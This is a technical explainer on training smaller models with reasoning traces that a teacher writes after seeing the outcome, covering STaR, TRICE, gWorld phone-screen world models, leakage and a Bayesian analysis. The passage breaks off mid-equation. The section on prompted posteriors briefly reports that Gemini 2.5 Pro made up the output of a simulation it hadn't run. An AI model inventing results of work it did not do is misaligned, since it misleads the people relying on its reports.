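# Training smaller models on explanations that a stronger model writes after seeing the outcome

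## What does it mean to learn from explanations written after the fact?

Developers often train one language model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger, though a model can also serve as its own teacher. Much of this text consists of reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before it gives a prediction or an answer.

In hindsight rationalisation, the teacher model writes its reasoning after seeing the outcome. A developer gives it a situation, an action and the outcome that followed, and asks for reasoning that appears to predict that outcome. The student model then learns to produce the reasoning and the outcome from the situation and the action alone. The outcome is called privileged information because the teacher sees it during training but the student will not have it when it is used.

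### One tap on a phone

In a shopping app, for example, the screen shows a basket with a lamp at £30 and a pair of socks at £8, a total of £38, and a small bin icon beside each item. The user taps the bin beside the socks. On the next screen the socks are gone, the total is £30, and a grey strip along the bottom lets the user undo the change.

The basket, the tap and the new screen make up one transition, which consists of a current state, an action and the next state. A world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) write this as a function, $\hat{s}_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}(s_t, a_t)$, in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of world models that work in text. An agent (a model that operates software or a device) can use such a function to compare several actions before taking any.

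Suppose a developer wants a small world model that reasons before it predicts. A teacher that sees only the basket and the tap might write this blind trace:

> A bin icon normally deletes the item next to it. Apps often require confirmation before deleting something. A box will probably open over the basket, with one button to confirm removing the socks and one to cancel.

That is a fair guess, and for this app it is wrong. A teacher that also sees the next screen might write this look-ahead trace:

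> A bin icon normally deletes the item next to it. The socks will disappear from the list and only the lamp will remain. The total will fall from £38 to £30. A strip will appear at the bottom with an option to undo the change.

The student receives the same input in both cases, a picture of the basket and the position of the tap. The next screen appears only in the target, where the student must produce it after the trace.

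Anyone looking at the basket can subtract 8 from 38, but the basket doesn't show whether this app asks for confirmation or offers to undo. The look-ahead trace is still as definite about the undo strip as about the subtraction. The strip is a small example of leakage, which is information about the outcome that enters a trace even though nobody could infer it from the student's input. The student learns a useful fact if most shopping apps offer an undo strip, but if apps vary, it learns to state guesses as certainties.

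The training step is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the student so that it reproduces a given text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Write $x$ for the input, $r$ for the trace and $y$ for the outcome. The quantity to minimise is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i} \log P(r_i \mid x, r_{<i}) \;-\; \sum_{k} \log P(y_k \mid x, r, y_{<k}).$$

The first sum covers the trace and the second covers the outcome. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) write out this split for mathematics problems in *HEAL*. No term depends on how the teacher produced $r$, so blind and look-ahead traces enter the formula in the same way. Any difference in what the student learns therefore has to come from the words in the traces.

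### A next state, an action or an answer

The same trick works on three kinds of target, and they differ more than the shared formula suggests.

In the basket example, the teacher explains a next state. If the developer instead wants a student that chooses taps, the teacher has to explain the recorded action, such as why a user who looked at the basket tapped the bin. *CoT-Factory* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that work at a computer's command line. The explaining model is given the history and the action the agent took, but not the response or anything later, so its hindsight covers only the choice of action. Often, several actions would have been sensible. At one step in the paper's data, the recorded agent wrote a release audit, while a second model, choosing its own action from the same history, began by inspecting past changes to the code.

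The last kind of target is the correct answer to a question. The teacher sees a math problem and its solution, then writes an answer-conditioned trace, which is reasoning that ends at that solution.

Most of the controlled evidence comes from questions with correct answers, because a program can easily check those. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had one model write traces for the same mathematics problems with and without the answer in view, then trained that same model on each set. The model did worse when trained on the traces written with the answer in view. They believe theirs is the first controlled experiment to isolate this difference. But much of the practical appeal of hindsight is in predicting next states, as in gWorld, the phone-screen world model that Koh, Han and colleagues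 (2026) describe in *Generative Visual Code Mobile World Models*.

Results from one kind of target do not necessarily carry over to another. A good enough solver could work out the answer to a mathematics problem from the question alone. A screen, however, shows only part of the system that produces the next screen, and some of what appears there, such as a new message or a designer's choice of layout, cannot be predicted from anything the student can see. This makes leakage a bigger worry for world models than for mathematics. It is a smaller worry in another respect, because predicting the result of many taps requires little derivation, whereas the purpose of training on mathematics is to learn how to derive answers.

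### How ordinary distillation works

In the usual way of passing reasoning from a teacher model to a student, the teacher doesn't see the correct answer. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) describes the procedure. The teacher reads each question and writes a reasoning trace and an answer. A program discards attempts whose answers don't match the known correct one, a step called rejection sampling. The student, a smaller model, then trains on the rest. In a well-known example of large-scale distillation, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers used 800,000 samples to fine-tune six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

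This method also uses the correct answer, but only to filter traces after the teacher has written them. Every trace that remains was therefore produced by a model working from the same input the student gets. Hindsight rationalisation doesn't guarantee this, because the teacher sees the answer before it writes.

This guarantee is limited because the filter checks the answer but not the steps. Blind distillation also doesn't reliably help. When Kajitsuka and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5 students of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on published sets of blind mathematics traces, most of them scored lower than before. Some of those students were larger than their teachers, which is unusual for distillation, but the result still matters for interpreting later comparisons. A method that beats blind distillation may only have lowered the student's score by less, and ruling that out requires the student's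 score from before the training.

The filter also works better for numbers, which either match or don't, than for predicted screens, which can differ in many trivial ways and still be acceptable. Li and colleagues note that text environments rarely have a single correct next state. Rejecting bad blind predictions of a next state therefore requires a judge, which takes more resources than a string comparison and also makes mistakes.

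### Why anyone wants hindsight

Records of what happened are plentiful. Li and colleagues' survey includes a collection of 1.06 million real web sessions and a project that turned 384,000 existing human conversations into training data for models of users. Phone sessions and code repositories provide more. But hardly any of these records contain reasoning. People don't write down why they tapped a button, and Zhu and colleagues point out that companies with the strongest models often withhold the models' internal reasoning.

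Training an agent on the bare records, without the traces, can make it worse. Zhu and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that completed 18.35% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line jobs. Training it on recorded actions with the reasoning removed cut its success rate to 3.33%, while training it on the same kind of records with the original reasoning raised the rate to 28.46%. Part of the drop may come from teaching a model that already reasons to stop reasoning. These results are also about choosing actions, so they are weaker evidence about a model that predicts screens.

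Blind attempts often can't supply the missing traces because the teacher fails too many of them. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, only 768 of the 2,500 traces the teacher wrote unaided solved their problem, so rejection sampling would discard more than two thirds of them. Extra attempts solve some of the remaining problems, but not all. When Zhang and colleagues let Qwen3-32B try problems from AIME 2025, an American competition for strong school students, 64 times each, it still found no correct solution to about 13% of the hard ones.

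The filter keeps easy problems and drops hard ones, so the student gets little practice where it needs it most. Zhang and colleagues call this the "Teacher Ceiling". Kajitsuka and colleagues provide indirect evidence that coverage matters. On a varied set of reasoning tasks, with students smaller than their teachers, they found that a stronger teacher helped mainly because it got more examples right and so supplied more data, and less because its reasoning was better.

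Recorded actions raise a similar difficulty. Zhu and colleagues asked a model to reason forward from the history and kept only the attempts that reached the recorded action. The model matched the record on 40.74% of first attempts, and after eight attempts 26.27% of the steps still had no match. Some of those misses were probably reasonable actions that the recorded agent didn't happen to take. Sampling until the model agrees with the record takes a lot of compute to explain a choice that could easily have gone differently.

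### Where the idea came from

The rationalisation step dates from *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), in which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to get a model to improve on its own reasoning. The same model, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters, was both teacher and student.

In each round, GPT-J read a few worked examples, then wrote a trace and an answer for each training question. If the answer was right, the trace went into the training set. If it was wrong, the model received the question again with the correct answer as a hint and wrote a new trace, which went into the training set only if it ended at that answer. Zelikman and colleagues then fine-tuned the original GPT-J on all the collected traces and used the fine-tuned model to start the next round.

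The model was given the correct answer as a hint only for problems it had failed to solve. Without the hint, the training loop eventually stalled, because a model that trains only on problems it can already solve learns nothing from the others. In one prompt, the question was where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" was marked as correct among five options. The sample trace below it gave the reasoning that the answer should be a place where groceries go before checkout, without mentioning the mark.

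Zelikman and colleagues removed the hint from the question before training, so that the model would learn from the trace as if it had found the reasoning unaided. If the hint had stayed in, the model could have learned just to copy the answer from it, which would fail in use because there would be no hint.

The tests of the method used CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

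| What GPT-J trained on | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| Its own successful blind traces | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| Those, plus traces written with the hint | 72.5 | 10.7 |

The gain on CommonsenseQA is real, but its cause is unclear. The model trained on 86.7% of the questions with hints and 69.7% without, so the improvement may come from wider coverage alone, not from reasoning backwards. On GSM8K, hints added traces for only 0.5% of the training problems, and the run with hints lasted ten more rounds, so the difference of 0.6 points is close to meaningless. Hints helped most visibly with adding long numbers. After one round of training with them, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32%, and the model went on to learn several lengths at once. Without hints, it had to get good at each length before it made progress on the next.

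Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling more attempts with more randomness as an alternative. This produced worse models because more of the attempts reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. Their own filter also accepted some CommonsenseQA traces that merely asserted that the chosen option had whatever property the question asked for.

These results are now dated. Qwen3-8B, which is not much larger than GPT-J, scored 95.4% on GSM8K after Lee and colleagues trained it on reasoning traces it had written without seeing the answers. Training on clumsy explanations could lower a score that high by a lot, whereas GPT-J's score was too low to fall much.

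The procedure has changed little. In *Teaching the Way, Not the Answer* (2026), which deals with questions about images, two large teacher models first try each question without seeing the answer, then get more attempts. They see the answer only for questions they still haven't solved, and the stored training example leaves it out. Other projects show the teacher the answer without waiting for it to fail. The teacher for *MatVerse* (2026), a materials science model, is given the correct answer whenever one is on file and told to write as if solving the problem from scratch. For gWorld, Koh and colleagues likewise show their teacher the next screen for every transition.

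## How is such a dataset built, and does it work?

gWorld is the fullest worked example of hindsight rationalisation for a world model. Koh and colleagues, most of them at the Korean company Trillion Labs, released it in February 2026 and revised the paper in May. Given a phone screenshot and an action, such as a tap at certain coordinates, gWorld writes a reasoning trace and then a web page in HTML that should look like the next screen. A browser turns the code into a picture in about 0.3 seconds.

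Predicting the next phone screen as HTML code keeps most of its text and visual detail. Models that generate the picture directly tend to garble small text, which phone screens are full of, and models that describe the screen in words lose its layout, icons and colours. Language models have already seen a great deal of HTML in training. Because HTML is text, a developer can also put a reasoning trace in front of the predicted screen and train on the two together.

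### From recorded sessions to training pairs

The data comes from four public collections of phone sessions: Android in the Wild, GUIOdyssey, AndroidControl and AMEX. Other researchers recorded them to train agents, so each session is a series of screenshots with the action taken at each one. Koh and colleagues split the sessions into transitions from one screenshot to the next, so a session with $T$ screenshots yields $T-1$ transitions. The four collections hold about 3.7 million transitions, and gWorld's training set uses 260,000 of them.

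Each transition goes through the teacher, Gemini 3 Flash, twice. Google hasn't published this model's size, but it is much more capable than the students. In one call, Gemini sees only the next screenshot $s_{t+1}$ and rewrites it as HTML, $c_{t+1}$. Koh and colleagues ask for all the visible text, for buttons whose purpose a user could guess, and for simple placeholders where the screen had images. In the other call, Gemini sees the current screenshot, the action and the next screenshot, and writes a look-ahead trace $r_t$. With $G$ for Gemini, the steps are

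$$c_{t+1} = G(s_{t+1}), \qquad r_t = G(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

and the student trains on the pair

$$(s_t, a_t) \;\rightarrow\; (r_t, c_{t+1}).$$

The trace and the code come from separate calls, and they agree only because Gemini saw the same screenshot when writing both. The published algorithm adds every pair to the dataset without comparing the trace with the code or checking whether the trace uses only what the first screen shows.

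The students are Qwen3 VL 8B and 32B, open-weight models that read images and text. Koh and colleagues fine-tuned them for five passes over the data and left the part that processes images unchanged. They expect the trace to split a hard prediction into two easier steps, in which the student first works out in words what will change and then turns that description into code.

### What the look-ahead prompt asks for

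The short prompt for the trace gives Gemini both screenshots, with the action drawn on the earlier one. A tap appears as a red circle with a yellow dot, and a scroll as a blue line. Koh and colleagues ask Gemini to reason about the next state "as if you were only given the current screenshot" and add, "Focus only on the changes that can be predicted from the current screenshots." They also forbid any mention of the drawn marks or the true next screen.

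The ban on mentioning the next screen only affects the wording. It stops Gemini from writing that the second image shows an undo strip, which would make no sense to a student model that doesn't see the second image. But Gemini, having seen the strip, could still write that one will appear. Only the limit to predictable changes addresses this. To follow it, Gemini must judge what someone could have predicted without seeing the outcome, even though it has seen the outcome itself. It is doubtful whether models can do this, so it needs separate evidence.

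Suppose Gemini follows the prompt perfectly, and its trace for the basket covers the socks and the total but leaves out the strip. The HTML still contains the strip, because Gemini copied it from the real screen, so the student must produce it without any mention in the trace. The prompt can therefore keep unpredictable details out of the explanation but not out of the prediction. Koh and colleagues partly want this. They would like gWorld to fill the inbox with believable messages when a user opens an email app, although nobody could know the real ones from the home screen.

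### How well the trained models predict screens

Koh and colleagues built six benchmarks for the test. Four each contain 500 held-out transitions from the collections that supplied the training data. The other two come from outside those collections. One has 686 transitions from 18 apps in AndroidWorld, a test environment for phone agents, and the other has 495 transitions from 14 apps popular in Korea, nearly all with Korean text on the screen.

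The main measure is instruction accuracy. Three judge models (GPT-5 Mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash) each look at the current screen, the action and the predicted screen, and decide whether the prediction is a plausible result of the action. The score is the average of their verdicts. If the HTML doesn't render, the prediction fails automatically.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Failed to render (%) | Accuracy among rendered screens (%) |
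| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 VL 8B, untrained | 29.2 | 40.1 | 49 |
| gWorld 8B | 74.9 | 1.4 | 76 |
| Qwen3 VL 32B, untrained | 52.5 | 11.0 | 59 |
| gWorld 32B | 79.6 | 0.6 | 80 |
| GLM-4.6V 106B | 67.4 | 2.5 | 69 |
| Llama 4 402B | 55.7 | 9.2 | 61 |

("Untrained" here means without gWorld's training. The last column divides each model's average accuracy by the share of its screens that rendered.)

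These are large gains, and gWorld 8B beats open models many times its size. But two in five of the untrained 8B model's screens failed to render. Counting only screens that rendered, the 8B model's gain falls from about 46 points to about 27. So a good part of the improvement comes from learning to write working HTML, which is useful but has little to do with foresight. The test prompt may also have hurt the untrained models, because it calls for reasoning followed by HTML, while one of its rules is to return only the HTML.

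The judges never see the real next screen, so they assess whether the prediction is plausible. If gWorld predicted a box asking the user to confirm the removal of the socks, a judge would probably pass it, even though this app removes them immediately. A separate measure compares numerical summaries of the predicted and real images. On that measure, gWorld 8B scored 70.3% and the untrained model 51.8%. This check is crude. Emu3.5, a model that generates images, scored 70.5% largely by returning the current screen almost unchanged, though its instruction accuracy was only 25.8%.

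Gemini 3 Flash is a bigger worry, because it wrote gWorld's training data and is also one of the three judges. Models often favour text that resembles their own, which is partly why Koh and colleagues use several judges. For the 32B model, the average gain over the untrained version is 37 points with Gemini as judge, 25 with GPT-5 Mini and 19 with Claude. For the 8B model, the gains are 52, 49 and 36 points. The improvement is substantial under all three judges, so it isn't an artefact of Gemini's preference for its own style, but the scores from the two independent judges are the safer guide to its size.

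Twelve annotators also ranked the models' predictions on 100 examples. Each example had four anonymous predictions in random order, and the annotators, unlike the judge models, could see the true next screen. gWorld 32B came first, with an average rank of 1.68. gWorld 8B came second at 2.16, barely ahead of the much larger Qwen3 VL 235B at 2.19. The judge models had put Qwen3 VL 235B more than 23 points behind gWorld 8B. The untrained 8B model came last, so the training still looks worthwhile.

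### More data, longer sessions and agents

Koh and colleagues also trained the 8B model on 37,000, 77,000, 129,000 and 240,000 samples, and accuracy rose with each increase. They fitted a power law, $y = ax^b$, to the scores, with an average $R^2$ of 0.948 (1 would be a perfect fit), and expect further gains from the millions of unused transitions. More data probably would help, but a curve with two free parameters fits four steadily rising points quite easily, and accuracy can't follow a power law past 100%. Each larger dataset contained more screens, code and traces, so these runs can't show which of them mattered.

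The gWorld models did much worse in an independent test. *GUI-CC* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fed each predicted screen back into the model as the starting point for the next prediction, as happens when a world model replaces a real phone. The test used 500 recorded sessions from GUIOdyssey, one of gWorld's training sources. The two gWorld models scored between 19.0 and 23.2 out of 100 on whether the predicted screen showed the action's intended effect, depending on their size and whether they could see earlier steps. *Code2World* (2026), another model that predicts phone screens as code, scored 35.4 without the earlier steps and 49.1 with them.

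gWorld trained on single transitions, so errors that build up over a session are no surprise. Part of the gap may also come from the input format, since Fu and colleagues store taps as pixel coordinates and gWorld's published examples use coordinates scaled to a fixed range. Even so, the result is a reason not to read 75% accuracy on single steps as reliability over ten. gWorld's screens remained readable and usable, with scores above 90 on that measure. They just often failed to show what the action should have done.

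The agent test measures whether such predictions help a model choose its next action. Koh and colleagues gave an agent three possible actions at each step of a recorded session. The world model predicted the screen each action would lead to. The agent rated the three predicted screens and chose the action with the best rating. The table gives the share of steps where the agent chose the recorded action.

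| How the agent chose | Gemini 2.5 Flash as agent (%) | GPT-5 Mini as agent (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directly | 62.3 | 44.2 |
| By rating each action, without predicted screens | 52.5 | 55.8 |
| With screens from untrained Qwen3 VL 8B | 47.5 | 45.4 |
| With screens from gWorld 8B | 69.9 | 67.2 |

The conference poster by Koh and colleagues reports that agents scored 22.4 points higher with gWorld than with the untrained 8B model. But the untrained model's predictions made the Gemini agent perform worse than it did with no predictions. Compared with the same agents choosing directly, without predictions, gWorld added 7.6 points for Gemini and 23 for GPT-5 Mini.

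Koh and colleagues always included the recorded action among the three options, because most of the agents they tried often failed to propose it themselves. The test therefore measures how well predictions help an agent recognise a good action supplied to it. They describe the result as a potential gain, which seems right.

The agent itself stayed the same in this test while the source of the predictions changed. When developers instead train the agent to make predictions, it can get better at its tasks for reasons other than better prediction. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for predicting what would happen next in a text simulation of household tasks. In a control run, they rewarded it for matching observations taken from unrelated transitions. Its prediction accuracy was 57% after training on the true observations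 and 27% after the control run. The share of tasks it completed on a single attempt differed much less, rising from 11.5% before any training to 37.3% with the true observations and 34.6% with the unrelated ones. It still completed 30.4% when a coin flip decided the rewards. Most of the improvement came from being trained at all, which made the agent weigh more options and get stuck in fewer loops.

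### How much do the traces contribute?

All of these results come from the whole pipeline. gWorld's student models learned from hundreds of thousands of real transitions, from clean HTML and from look-ahead traces, and any of the three could have raised the scores.

Training on real transitions helps even without reasoning traces. In *How to Train Your World Model*, Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of roughly 7 to 31 billion parameters on transitions alone, with no teacher model. They used five text environments, including household tasks, a simulated online shop and negotiations. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, a judge model rated predictions as closer to the truth after fine-tuning than before. In the online shop, Llama3-8B's score rose from 4.8 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale.

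In *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide similar evidence from phones. They trained models to predict the next screen's HTML directly from a screenshot and an action. Two large models, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the code for the training targets. On a benchmark from the Code2World project, their 8B model scored 85.4 overall, compared with 50.6 for Qwen3 VL 8B without such training. Their model also beat gWorld in Fu and colleagues' test of longer sessions, with 44.0 to 47.6 for showing the action's effect.

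The comparison can't show whether the traces held gWorld back, because the two projects differ in many other ways. For example, Xu and colleagues cleaned their data far more strictly. They removed near-duplicates, code whose rendering didn't resemble the real screenshot, and blank search pages. They also showed Gemini 3 Flash the screens before and after each action, asked it for five actions that could explain the change, and dropped the transition if the recorded action wasn't among them. They kept 102,615 of about 263,000 transitions. The comparison does show that a phone-screen model can do very well without traces.

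There is still reason to expect traces to help somewhat. Li and colleagues note that most text world models predict the next state directly, but that training with written reasoning consistently improves predictions in the studies they survey. They expect reasoning to matter most when a prediction takes several steps, such as following a program through its branches, and think direct prediction is enough for simple dynamics. Many taps have simple effects, so traces may well help less with phone screens than with code.

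### Look-ahead traces against blind traces

In one experiment that bears directly on hindsight, Koh and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3 VL 8B on 37,000 transitions, with the same screenshots, actions and HTML targets. One copy learned from look-ahead traces and the other from blind traces, both written by Gemini 3 Flash. Both copies improved on the untrained model, and the one trained on look-ahead traces did better than the other on all five benchmarks shown.

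Koh and colleagues show the result in a chart and don't discuss the size of the difference. They trained one model of each kind, so they couldn't measure how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training. Agreement across five benchmarks makes luck a less likely explanation, but one lucky training run could still raise all five scores, since they come from the same two models. Using Gemini as the judge is less of a concern here than in the main results, because both models learned from text that Gemini wrote.

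The experiment doesn't show why the look-ahead traces worked better. In the basket example, Gemini's blind trace predicts that a box will open to confirm the removal of the socks. The HTML that follows it in the training pair was copied from the real next screen, which has no box and no socks, so the two halves of the pair contradict each other.

Supervised fine-tuning cannot detect that the trace is wrong, so it trains the student to predict a box and then write a screen without one. Enough pairs like this teach the student that its reasoning is a poor guide to the code it writes next, while still training it to predict boxes. In use, it may follow its trace and draw the wrong screen, or ignore the trace and gain nothing from having written it. A look-ahead trace avoids this conflict because its author saw the screen that the code describes.

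So look-ahead traces could do better just because they match their targets. If so, the experiment is better evidence that mismatched pairs do harm than that hindsight has any special value. In mathematics, rejection sampling would have removed most mismatched pairs, but Koh and colleagues kept every blind trace and replaced only the code that would have come with it.

Nobody has counted how many of those 37,000 blind traces described the wrong screen. In a smaller check, Koh and colleagues had Gemini predict the next screen blind for 100 transitions, HTML included, and compared its predictions with HTML made from the real next screens. Claude 4.5 Opus, as judge, accepted 84.8% of the blind predictions and 86.7% of the real screens. With Gemini 3 Pro as judge, the figures were 94.6% and 100%. Gemini's blind predictions were thus nearly as plausible as the real screens. This suggests that the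 problem with its blind traces is mainly that they describe a different plausible screen from the one in the target, and less that they are bad predictions.

The two kinds of trace also came from different prompts. For the look-ahead traces, Gemini received a screenshot with the tap marked and only had to write reasoning. For the blind traces, it received the general test prompt, which is mostly about writing good HTML and doesn't mention a mark. Gemini may have had to work out which button the user had pressed from coordinates alone, and mistakes in doing so would have made some of these traces worse for reasons unrelated to hindsight. The comparison would have been fairer with the tap marked in both cases.

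No copy was trained without traces, either. Both kinds of trace could be better than none, or the blind traces could be worse than none and the look-ahead traces harmless. The comparison with the untrained model doesn't show which is true, because Ashok and colleagues' results suggest that training on 37,000 screens with clean HTML would have improved the model even without traces.

Filtering can produce reasoning that matches its prediction without showing the model the outcome first. Alibaba's Qwen team used it for *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a pair of world models with 35 and 397 billion parameters that predict what happens in seven kinds of software environment, including Android phones, websites and command lines. For each training example, a general-purpose reasoning model predicted the next state three times. A separate judge model picked the best attempt, and the team discarded the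 example if that attempt scored too low. The reasoning and prediction normally agree because the same model writes both in a single attempt.

This approach requires three attempts and a round of judging for every example, and not every example survives. The Qwen team kept 7,094 of 10,250 examples (69.2%), including 86.5% of those for command lines, 67.7% for Android and 59.5% for websites. As in mathematics, the hard examples drop out, but on a phone many of those will be screens that no one could have predicted. Losing those screens may even help, because look-ahead traces for them are the most likely to contain leakage.

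The Qwen team didn't test look-ahead traces, and as of December 2026 no published study appears to compare them with blind traces filtered for correct predictions. A useful study would train the same student on look-ahead traces, on filtered blind traces and on no traces, using the same transitions each time. Otherwise the look-ahead student would also train on the hard screens that the filter removes, and its score would reflect that extra material as well as how its traces were written.

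## What does seeing the outcome change, in terms of probability?

Koh and colleagues' comparison did not settle whether look-ahead traces have any merit beyond agreeing with their targets. Probability theory can describe the ideal explanation of a known outcome and how much it harms a student to learn from a less than ideal one.

### The trace as a hidden variable

Write $s$ for the current state, $a$ for the action, $r$ for the trace and $s'$ for the next state. A recorded transition contains $s$, $a$ and $s'$ but no trace, so statisticians would call $r$ a hidden variable. A student that reasons before predicting writes a trace and then a next state. Its overall probability for the next state is therefore a sum over every trace it might write:

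$$p(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_r p(r \mid s,a)\, p(s' \mid s,a,r).$$

Zelikman and colleagues already wrote this sum for questions and answers in 2022. Once the outcome is known, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each trace in light of it:

$$p(r \mid s,a,s') \;\propto\; p(r \mid s,a)\; p(s' \mid s,a,r).$$

This distribution is the student's posterior. A trace ranks high in it only if the student might well have written it without seeing the outcome and the trace makes that outcome likely. Here is the basket example again, with invented numbers and only three possible traces.

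| Trace | Chance the student writes it blind | Chance of the real screen after it | Share of the posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A box will ask for confirmation | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| The socks will disappear at once | 39% | 50% | 90% |
| The socks will disappear and a grey undo strip will appear | 1% | 90% | 4% |

The trace that mentions the undo strip fits the real screen best, but its probability is only 4% because the student would rarely write it after seeing only the basket. So the ideal explanation of a known outcome is usually one that was reasonable beforehand. But a teacher that has seen the strip doesn't have to predict it from the basket, so it has no such reason to leave it out.

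Posterior traces are also the right ones to train on. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, derive this for questions whose answer can be read straight off the trace. The general form is

$$\nabla \log p(s' \mid s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim p(r \mid s,a,s')}\big[\nabla \log p(r \mid s,a) + \nabla \log p(s' \mid s,a,r)\big],$$

where $\nabla$ is the direction in which to adjust the student's parameters. The bracket is exactly what supervised fine-tuning computes for a trace and a next state. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore raises the probability of the recorded outcome, provided the traces come from the student's own posterior. That posterior moves as the student learns, so the developer has to keep drawing new traces. Alternating between the two steps is a standard statistical method from the 1970s called expectation-maximisation.

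The direct way to draw such traces is rejection sampling from the student, which takes $1/p(s' \mid s,a)$ attempts on average. That is about five attempts for the basket example and a thousand for an outcome that the student predicts one time in a thousand. When the outcome is a phone screen, rejection sampling would also require a judge to accept near matches.

### What a prompted teacher supplies instead

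Putting the outcome in the prompt avoids the wait. *In-Token Rationality Optimization* (2025) calls the resulting distribution an "estimated posterior", but nothing in the procedure makes it follow Bayes' rule. The teacher is told to write an explanation that fits the outcome, which covers the second factor in the formula. The instruction to write as if the outcome were unknown is the only part that addresses the first factor, how likely the student was to write the trace blind. Even when following that instruction, a much more capable teacher, such as Gemini for gWorld, will write different traces than the student would. *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards* (2026) also notes a mismatch in position, since the prompt puts the answer before the reasoning that should lead to it.

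Models don't reliably produce correct posteriors on request, either. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), Gemma 4 31B had to update its beliefs about four hypotheses after an observation. When it answered directly, it favoured the right hypothesis but got the probabilities wrong. It got them exactly right only when it reasoned in writing first. On a harder version, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the output of a simulation it hadn't run. A model given a look-ahead prompt could write vastly more than four different traces, and it isn't told to calculate a posterior over them.

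Training on the teacher's traces still has some justification. For any way $q$ of writing traces with the outcome in view,

$$\log p(s' \mid s,a) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(s' \mid s,a,r)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(r \mid s,a,s') \,\|\, p(r \mid s,a)\big).$$

Fine-tuning on the teacher's traces raises the right-hand side, which is a lower bound on the probability of the outcome. This bound is low when the student would never have written the traces. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) therefore also trains the model that sees the answer, to bring its traces closer to the ideal. But *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) warns that improving that model doesn't guarantee that the model that sees only the question improves.

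### How TRICE corrects the samples

Phan and colleagues designed TRICE to start from hinted traces and then move towards the true posterior. Google's PaLM 2-M was both teacher and student. They trained a learned prefix to its prompt and left its weights alone. TRICE works as follows:

1. The model writes one trace for each training question with the answer in view, and TRICE stores it.
2. At each training step, the model writes a new trace for the question without the answer.
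3. If the new trace reaches the correct answer, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise the stored one stays.
4. The model trains on the stored trace if that trace reaches the correct answer.

Repeatedly replacing traces this way is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for sampling from distributions that are hard to sample directly. The first time the model solves a question unaided, its new trace replaces the hinted one. If the model never solves the question, the hinted trace stays, so the correction doesn't help with the hardest questions. A refinement also lowers the probability of traces that reach wrong answers.

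The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks.

| Training method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only | 70.4 | 19.4 |
| STaR | 62.0 | 53.5 |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6 | 77.9 |
| TRICE with the refinement | 72.8 | 74.7 |

TRICE beat STaR by a wide margin, but hints explain at most part of the gap, because STaR also trained for many steps on a fixed set of traces and had nearly memorised them. Rejection sampling, which uses no hints, did slightly better than TRICE on GSM8K. I read the table as evidence for training on fresh traces that the model wrote unaided, and as only weak evidence about hindsight.

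Phan and colleagues also tried training a better hinted writer. It first learned to produce empty traces. After careful tuning, it wrote the reasoning the blind model would have written, mistakes included, then added the correct answer, which had no connection to that reasoning. In one run, its text differed from the blind model's by 0.61 nats over the reasoning and 42.5 nats over the final answer (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

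Even so, hints can beat a rough version of the statistically correct method. In *Learning to Reason in LLMs by Expectation Maximization*, Lee, Kveton and colleagues (2025) trained five models of roughly 1.5 to 8 billion parameters to predict human ratings, each on its own reasoning traces. Traces written with the human rating shown gave the best accuracy in 22 of 25 comparisons on rated chatbot responses and 15 of 20 on rated summaries. Qwen2.5-3B predicted correctness ratings with 43.9% accuracy when it had a hint for every trace, compared with 40.5% for STaR and 26.6% for rejection sampling.

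Rejection sampling had only one attempt per example in the main runs and at most five in a follow-up, so it mostly keeps examples where the human already agreed with the model. Some untrained models scored about 5% on a seven-point scale, worse than guessing, so much of the gain may come from learning which ratings people usually give. Ratings, like phone screens, depend partly on things the input doesn't show. Lee, Kveton and colleagues expect hints to help less in complex mathematics.

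### Where the difficulty goes

The training loss has one part for the trace and one for the next state. A student with unlimited data and capacity would bring each part down to its entropy $H$, the average number of bits of surprise that remain. Those two entropies obey an identity:

$$\underbrace{H(r \mid s,a)}_{\text{cost of the trace}} + \underbrace{H(s' \mid s,a,r)}_{\text{cost of the next state}} = \underbrace{H(s' \mid s,a)}_{\text{unpredictability of the outcome}} + \underbrace{H(r \mid s,a,s')}_{\text{variety in the teacher's wording}}.$$

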